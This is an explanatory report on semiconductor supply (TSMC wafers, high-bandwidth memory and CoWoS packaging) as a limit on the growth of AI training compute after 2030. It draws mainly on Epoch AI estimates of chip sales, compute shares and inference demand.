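# Chip and memory supply as a limit on the growth of AI training compute after 2030

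## Training compute and the factories behind it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown several-fold a year since about 2010. Faster chips, longer training runs and more money all contributed, as did AI's rising share of the world's most advanced chips and memory, which left a smaller share for phones, PCs and other products. AI's share cannot exceed 100%, and as it nears that limit, the supply of AI computing power can grow only as fast as factories expand and engineers get more computing out of each piece of silicon. Some forecasters therefore expect training compute to grow more slowly after about 2030.

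### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, also defines training compute as a total number of operations, and notes that regulators increasingly use that total to identify models of potential concern.

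Four quantities multiply together to give it:

number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below 1, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or one another.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when working with 16-bit numbers. Seventy-two days is 6.2 million seconds. At full speed the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI puts the actual run at 4 × 10²⁵, which implies a utilisation of about 40%:

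16,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. The H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double the operations in a run without buying more chips.

The H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI needs. Newer accelerators are much faster than older ones, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of chips with the same peak speed as one H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than ninety times the size of Meta's cluster for Llama. The unit covers only peak speed, and two chips with the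 same rating can perform quite differently on real work.

Here, annual output means the computing power of the AI chips made in a year, and installed stock means the computing power of all AI chips in service at one time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were already running, depending on how long chips wait between sale and first use. A training run uses part of the installed stock for a few months. Other chips are used to answer users' questions, run experiments, or select posts for social media feeds.

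### How fast training compute has grown

The usual estimate is that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Epoch AI derived it in 2024 from models released between 2010 and May of that year, so it does not cover later models. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, the yearly factor was 5.3 over the whole period but only about 4.2 after 2018.

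Epoch AI also checked the figure by working forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in 2020. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's separate estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two.

Most of the increase came from three of the factors in the formula. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Utilisation seems to have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though only 22 models had usable figures.

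Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But companies disclose little about their recent models, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 to mid-2026 would give about 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly four to seven times as much. There is not enough public data to tell whether larger runs have gone unreported or growth has fallen below the trend.

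In December 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. The forum user backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. The trend of 4 to 5 times a year therefore describes the largest known training runs and is a poor guide to the compute that a typical leading model of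 2026 required.

Chip sales are easier to track because they appear in company accounts. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew at a rate of roughly 6 times a year, as buyers rushed for the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It may only be a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

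Over three years, chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year increases about 16-fold, while training compute growing 4-fold a year increases 64-fold. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if developers train for longer, use more of their chips for the largest run, or rent a larger share of the world's stock, but none of these can continue indefinitely. Even the 2.5-fold growth in supply came partly from components diverted to AI from other buyers.

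### One accelerator, from wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not make them. A handful of other companies make the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, in stages that mostly have to happen in a fixed order. The times below for the first three stages come from Epoch AI's supply-chain model and are counted back from the sale of the finished chip.

| Stage | Main companies | Approximate timing |
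|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | TSMC, with machines from ASML | Finished 10 weeks before sale (range 8–14) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Needed 8 weeks before sale (range 8–16) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Begins 8 weeks before sale (range 6–10) |
| Server and installation | Server makers, cloud companies | Chip in use 3 to 6 months after sale |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers | About 2 years to build, in parallel with the chips |

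Processors are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 12 inches across, and the output of a chip factory, or fab, is counted in wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic, which here means processors made with the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre (nm) processes. The numbers name successive generations. The B300 is made with a process from the 5 nm family, and Rubin with the 3 nm process, which TSMC calls N3.

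Machines build up the circuits layer by layer inside the fab's cleanroom, a dust-free hall. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. A finished 3 nm wafer costs around $20,000 and yields dozens of usable accelerator processors. Epoch AI estimates that fabs worldwide produced about 3.8 million wafers at 5 nm and 3 nm in 2025, for all purposes.

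SEMI, the industry's trade association, calculates that cycle time, the average time a wafer takes to go through all its steps in the fab, has also lengthened by 14.8% a year since 2020. At that pace, it would double in five years. When cycle time lengthens, the same tools complete fewer wafers in the same number of running hours.

TSMC makes the processor, and other factories make the memory. A processor can multiply numbers only as fast as they reach it, and DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, is too slow when it sits elsewhere on a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce it. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. The processor and memory supply chains overlap. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan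 Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists the base dies of HBM stacks among the uses of the company's 3 nm process, so a shortage of those wafers can delay memory production too.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Technicians first test the wafer and cut it into individual chips, or dies, which takes one to four weeks. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), then sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A failure here is expensive because it can ruin both a good processor and its memory.

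An accelerator cannot ship until it has all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Analysts estimate that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. As the packaging shortage eased, memory became the scarcest component. Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027, with processor wafers becoming a more serious constraint as accelerators move to 3 nm. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only about 12% of its leading-edge logic capacity.

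After sale, the accelerator goes into a server, the server into a rack, and the rack into a data centre with networking and cooling. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. But chip sellers sometimes record a sale while the hardware is still with a server maker, so Epoch AI allows one to two quarters between sale and use. Adding the ten weeks before sale gives about five to eight months between a processor wafer leaving the fab and its chips being used.

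Adding a factory takes much longer than those months. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, quotes TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. For example, TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

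### Power and data centres

Many discussions of the limits on AI are about electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. Local power shortages may well hold back particular projects before then.

Over a longer period, chip supply could become a tighter limit than power. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, while a fab takes three to five to reach full output. The case is weaker for power stations, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a large expansion of natural gas or solar supply would also take three to five years. But AI started with a far smaller share of electricity than of advanced memory. American power stations generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, and all the country's data centres, most of them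 doing work unrelated to AI, used about 20. Epoch AI also expected the equipment to power a large training run in 2030 to cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford to generate its own electricity. Developers can also choose between gas, solar and the grid, with many suppliers of each, whereas chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

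## Which sources of compute growth can run out

Multiplying together all the sources of growth in training compute gives a version of the earlier formula that begins at the factory:

training compute = wafers made × AI's share of them × FLOP/s per wafer × one developer's share of AI chips × the part given to one training run × time

The first three factors give the annual output of AI computing power. The next two narrow this to the chips used in a single run, and the last converts their speed into a total number of operations. Utilisation also belongs in the product, but it has risen slowly enough to leave out here. Strictly, a developer's share is a share of the installed stock, which includes chips from earlier years. While output grows at a steady rate, the stock grows at the same rate, so the difference does not affect growth rates. It starts to matter when output growth slows, because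 growth in the stock slows later.

### Growth rates multiply, and shares stop at 100%

If factories make 1.2 times as many wafers as the year before, and each wafer yields 1.4 times as much computing power, output rises to 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 times the previous year's. The table multiplies all six factors in the same way. Its numbers are invented, but they make chip output grow about 2.5-fold a year and training compute about fourfold, close to recent rates.

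| Factor | Yearly growth in the example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers made | 1.2 | Pace of building fabs and machines |
| AI's share of wafers | 1.5 | Cannot pass 100% |
| FLOP/s per wafer | 1.4 | Pace of chip engineering |
| Developer's share of AI chips | 1.33 | Cannot pass 100% |
| Part given to one run | 1.0 | Cannot pass 100% |
| Length of the run | 1.2 | About a year in practice |

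Once the two rising shares and the length of the run reach their limits, only wafers and FLOP/s per wafer still grow, and growth in training compute slows from fourfold to 1.68-fold a year. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies training compute by about 1,000, while 1.68-fold growth multiplies it by about 13. This slowdown happens even though the factories in this example expand and improve at the same pace throughout.

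AI's share of a component's supply also cannot exceed 100%, so if AI already takes a fraction *s*, its share can grow only once, by a factor of at most 1/*s*. AI used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, which left room for about an eightfold rise. The four largest AI chip designers already took 90% of HBM, so that share had almost no room to grow. The practical limits are lower because phones and PCs will still use some of the supply.

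The length of a training run, like a share, has a practical limit. At the recent growth rate of about 1.5-fold a year, run length would rise from Llama's 72 days to a full year in four years. A run much longer than that would probably be overtaken by one that started later with faster chips and better methods.

### Counting dollars instead of wafers

Many forecasts estimate training compute by multiplying a developer's spending on chips by the computing power each dollar buys, the share of that power used for one training run, and the length of the run.

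Epoch AI has measured computing power per dollar for 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. This ratio rose by about 49% a year from 2023 through 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300.

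Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of chip purchases in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold rise. Chips bought in 2025 also gave 91% more performance per dollar, which implies that the computing power sold grew about 3.1-fold. Epoch AI separately estimates that the computing capacity installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024. Both calculations cover the same chips but define speed differently, so this is about as close a match as one could expect.

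In the financial version, a physical shortage appears as a higher price. Suppose buyers double their spending in a year when factories can make only 1.5 times as many chips of the same kind. The average price rises by a third, so computing power per dollar falls by a quarter. The computing power bought therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, the same result as counting chips.

In 2026, rising prices made Anthropic's compute budget grow faster than the computing power it bought. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's filing with US regulators, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter. That includes $5 billion of short-term commitments,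 priced well above multi-year contracts for similar compute.

A forecaster who uses only the financial version may predict more chips than the factories can make, because it multiplies next year's budgets by last year's computing power per dollar. Profit margins cause a second problem because they also affect computing power per dollar. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays only its manufacturing partners' costs and margins, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's larger margin. If Nvidia halved its margin, computing power per dollar would jump even if factories made no more wafers.

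The physical version contains no prices, so it cannot show that expensive chips encourage companies to build fabs, or that AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. It also leaves out whether buyers can afford the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. If investors became unwilling to fund this, spending would become the limit, and some factory capacity could stand idle.

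Spending also depends on AI's share of the world economy, which cannot pass 100%. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of that running capacity.

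OpenAI's figure is the firmest, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert capacity into a number of chips. An H100, with its part of the server and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, an early Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. A 1.9-gigawatt fleet would equal 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it held only H100s, and 2.3 million if it held only GB200s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases followed the mix of chips Nvidia sold, and estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

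As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by likely rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or cooling as well. If they include cooling, the true number is lower, perhaps just over one million.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Capacity added late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap. A single Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible.

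Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September and extended them to five developers. The last column below gives each median as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of operational compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
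| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

With the newer medians, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million, a little above the May estimate. All five developers together used between 38% and 51%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but both use much of theirs to choose which ads and posts to show users, and Google rents about half of its compute to cloud customers. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work on video, biology and robotics account for much of the rest.

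The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the chip supply for a time by taking over compute that others now use. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's installed stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that the stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Epoch AI illustrates how soon that room could run out. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

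share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years, which is the second half of 2031 if growth is counted from the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, the share would reach 100% after about three and a half years. For all five developers together, starting from 40%, it would take a little over three years if their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's stock threefold. However, there is little evidence that DeepMind or Meta's lab is growing as fast as OpenAI.

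Plans for 2026 fit the illustration, but those for 2027 fall short of it. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would mean another year of roughly fourfold compute growth. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold.

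Taking compute from other companies also costs money, because they have reserved much of it under long contracts and a newcomer has to buy them out. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

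Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if total production does too. Even if computing power per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's gross world product. Epoch AI concludes that this pace is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Without that acceleration, it does not expect progress to stop, since companies could still add chips at a constant rate of spending and train new models on the compute they have.

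### How much room one training run has

A developer's largest training run can keep growing after its share of the world's chips has reached its limit, because one run uses only a small part of the developer's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and only a minority went to the final training runs of its models. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP also suggests that a single run uses a small part of a developer's compute.

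If all 16 million H100-equivalents had worked on one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 10²⁹ with 8-bit numbers. This is a rough upper bound on the size of a single run. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at most 1% of that bound. Its share of the world's compute was somewhat larger, because fewer chips were running when xAI trained it.

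A developer with 40% of the world's chips that gave half of them to a single run would be using 20% of world compute on that run, around twenty times Grok 4's share. If world compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grew fourfold, the largest run would take more than six years to go from Grok 4's share to 20%. The largest run could therefore stay on the old trend for some time after growth in the developer's total compute had slowed.

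A company that gave half its chips to one training run would have fewer left for serving paying users and for the experiments developers use to find better training methods.

### Training and serving users

Inference is using a trained model to answer requests. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI asks how many tokens the world's chips could produce and whether demand is likely to exceed that number.

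The calculation covers 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For each request, the chips first process the whole input at once, and their FLOP/s limit the speed. They then write the answer one token at a time. For every token they read the model and a record of the conversation from memory, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

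Chips can work on one group's inputs while they write another group's answers. Take a rack of 72 GB200s that serves *B* users at once, each with an input of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Before corrections for real-world losses, a full cycle takes whichever of these is longer:

- 1.5 × *B* milliseconds of calculation
- 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of moving data

The fixed 869 milliseconds, mostly the time needed to read the model for each token, is the same for one user or several hundred. Adding users therefore raises total output until *B* reaches about 870, when calculation becomes the limit. Epoch AI then allowed for a common technique that speeds up token generation and calibrated its performance model against 111 measured runs. Its final estimate was about 400,000 output tokens per second per rack.

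Scaled to all 3.4 million chips, that gives 20 billion output tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for inputs of 25,000, and 500 million for inputs of 128,000. The decline matters because AI agents accumulate input as they carry out long tasks such as programming. An average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

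Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI extrapolated from software engineers at Apple and Meta, whose employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Today's chips could meet that demand for short and medium inputs, but might not for the longest ones.

Demand is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, to grow 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has grown about tenfold a year. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in a little over two years. But token counts don't distinguish between large and small models, and if small models account for most of the increase, the number of chips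 needed has grown much less than tenfold. Some of the growth in use also came from falling prices, which a shortage would reverse.

Newer chips have increased inference capacity more than their FLOP/s would suggest. Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power with 8-bit numbers had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Counts of H100-equivalents miss most of this extra gain. A developer with a fixed number of requests could have served them with fewer chips and moved the rest to training. Reinforcement learning also benefits directly, because the model uses inference to write long attempts at a problem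 and then learns from the successful ones.

Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth in tokens, and demand could rise much further. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. It is uncertain whether customers would find paid work for that many agents. If they did, the agents would compete with training for a very large number of chips.

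But the same customers pay for the chips. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent 58% of that on compute and infrastructure, up from 48% in the second quarter, and made an operating loss. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million on compute, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Without paying users, Anthropic could hardly have increased its spending so quickly. Those users also make its long-term contracts credible to suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, with about half due by the end of 2030.

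When chips are easy to buy, a developer can spend its income from users on more compute for both inference and research, including training. In a shortage, much of the extra money goes into higher prices, and the two uses compete more directly. A developer might divide its compute evenly between them, as OpenAI did in 2025. If its total compute then triples in a year but inference needs four times as much as before, inference will take two-thirds of the new total, and compute for research and training will only double.

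Developers can free chips for training by serving users less. In 2026, Anthropic reduced usage limits at busy hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times. Developers can also raise prices, or keep their largest models for customers such as programmers and give everyone else smaller ones. But a developer that turns away too many paying customers will have less money for the next year's chips.

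## How AI came to take most leading-edge processor wafers

By 2025, AI's share of packaging and high-bandwidth memory had almost reached its ceiling, but its share of leading-edge wafers was only about 12%. The wafer share rose quickly in 2026 because the main AI chip designers were all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process, N3. AI now takes more than half of N3 wafers, and phone makers have begun looking for capacity elsewhere. AI probably does not yet take most leading-edge wafers once the 5 nm and 2 nm processes are included, so its overall share has more room to grow than its share of N3.

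### How Epoch AI worked out the 2025 shares

Chip designers do not publish the number of wafers they buy, so Epoch AI worked backwards from sales. For Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, it estimated how many chips of each kind the company had sold, mostly from revenue and typical prices. It added an allowance for the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, and then converted chips into wafers:

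wafers used = chips made × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × fraction of dies that work)

Epoch AI also estimated the world total. It divided TSMC's revenue from its 5 nm and 3 nm processes by likely wafer prices, then scaled the result up to include the roughly 10% of capacity that belongs to other companies. The total covers September 2024 to August 2025 because some of the processors sold in 2025 were made in 2024. It is between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers, and 12% of that is about 400,000.

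Epoch AI estimated TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at about 600,000 wafers by interpolating monthly figures between analysts' year-end estimates. It measured high-bandwidth memory in dollars, starting from Micron's market-size estimates. The four designers took more than 90% of both the packaging capacity and the memory.

Most of the inputs are estimates, including wafer prices, yields and the number of chips sold. Sales are hardest to estimate when a company sells two generations of chip at different prices in the same quarter. Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values and reported the median. It considers the annual figures more reliable than the quarterly ones, and they agree fairly well with several outside estimates.

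In May 2026, Epoch AI published slightly different numbers, in which the four designers took 80 to 85% of packaging after TSMC's expansion in 2025 and about 11% of leading-edge wafers. The exact percentages are therefore much less certain than the finding that these designers took a far larger share of packaging than of wafers. Both versions leave out smaller designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, and the ordinary processors and networking chips inside AI servers, so AI's full share of wafers in 2025 was higher than 12%. Epoch AI did not estimate how much higher.

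### Packaging ran short first

In late 2024 the four designers already used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Few products besides AI accelerators needed this packaging, so AI companies could not get more by outbidding other industries and had to wait for new packaging lines. Processor wafers were also in heavy use, but most went into phones, PCs and other products. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, so wafer supply limited them less than packaging did.

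TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. Packaging needs less investment than wafer production. In 2026 TSMC set aside 70 to 80% of its capital budget for advanced processes and 10 to 20% for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. Chip designers can also turn to other packaging companies. Nvidia used Amkor to package some H200s for China, and Google and Amazon have begun to use an alternative from Intel.

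But the shortage came back in 2026. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described packaging as tight but easing. It said TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match its supply of N3 wafers, since extra packaging is useless without processors to put in it. In July, C.C. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

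Both accounts may be right. If TSMC planned its packaging around a limited supply of N3 wafers and then found ways to make more, packaging would fall behind again. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the Taiwanese press, mentions a possible expansion to 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028, almost four times the capacity at the end of 2025.

### Why the accelerators all moved to N3

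TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were among the customers. The first version had too many defects and cost too much for the improvement it offered, so wider use came only with a simpler and cheaper version.

Most AI accelerators stayed on the 5 nm family during this period. Their processors are many times larger than a phone's, so a single defect can ruin much more silicon, which gives their designers a good reason to let phone makers adopt a new process first. By 2025 and 2026 N3 was mature, and the designers' next generations were due at about the same time. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350X moved to N3 first. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in 2026, along with a smaller number of Meta's chips.

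Nvidia's new Vera CPU, the ordinary processor that works alongside Rubin, also uses N3, as do the newest network switches and some of the chips that send data through optical cables. Including these chips, Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. Phones and PC processors would get most of the rest.

TSMC had not built enough N3 capacity for so many new customers at once. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC also does not usually add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, as Wei explained in the October 2026 earnings call (transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*). This policy made a late surge in demand hard to meet.

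More money could not solve the problem quickly because TSMC lacked cleanroom space. TSMC could order more machines, but it had nowhere to install them until it built and equipped another cleanroom. Chiam and colleagues therefore expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years.

In the meantime, TSMC has found ways to make more N3 wafers in its existing fabs. It was due to run N3 at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some production steps to other fabs. It is also converting 5 nm machines to N3. The conversions help AI companies, but they add less to the total supply of leading-edge wafers than to N3 supply, because each converted machine stops making 5 nm wafers.

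These measures raised N3 capacity considerably. According to 정, it was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the Taiwanese press expected it to reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put it at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter of 2026, which was still not enough to fill all the orders. Reaching 180,000 would mean growth of more than 40% in a year when TSMC was short of cleanrooms.

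### Why 12% and 86% do not belong on one graph

The estimates of AI's share of advanced wafers count different products and different wafers, so the sevenfold rise they appear to show over two years may partly reflect those differences.

| Estimate | AI's share | Counted as AI | Counted in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 12% | Accelerators from four US designers | All 5 nm and 3 nm wafers |
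| Chiam and colleagues, 2026 | Just under 60% | Accelerators, their host CPUs and networking chips | TSMC's N3 wafers |
| Chiam and colleagues, 2027 | 86% | Accelerators, their host CPUs and networking chips | TSMC's N3 wafers |

The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, a news summary of the SemiAnalysis work, mistakenly attributes the whole 86% to accelerators in its opening lines.

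If N3 capacity averaged 160,000 wafers a month in 2026, TSMC could make about 1.9 million N3 wafers that year, and AI's 60% would be about 1.1 million. Nvidia was still selling more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips, and Blackwell uses the 5 nm family. If Blackwell and other older chips took another 400,000 wafers, the number used by all the accelerators in Epoch AI's count for 2025, AI would have used roughly 1.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2026.

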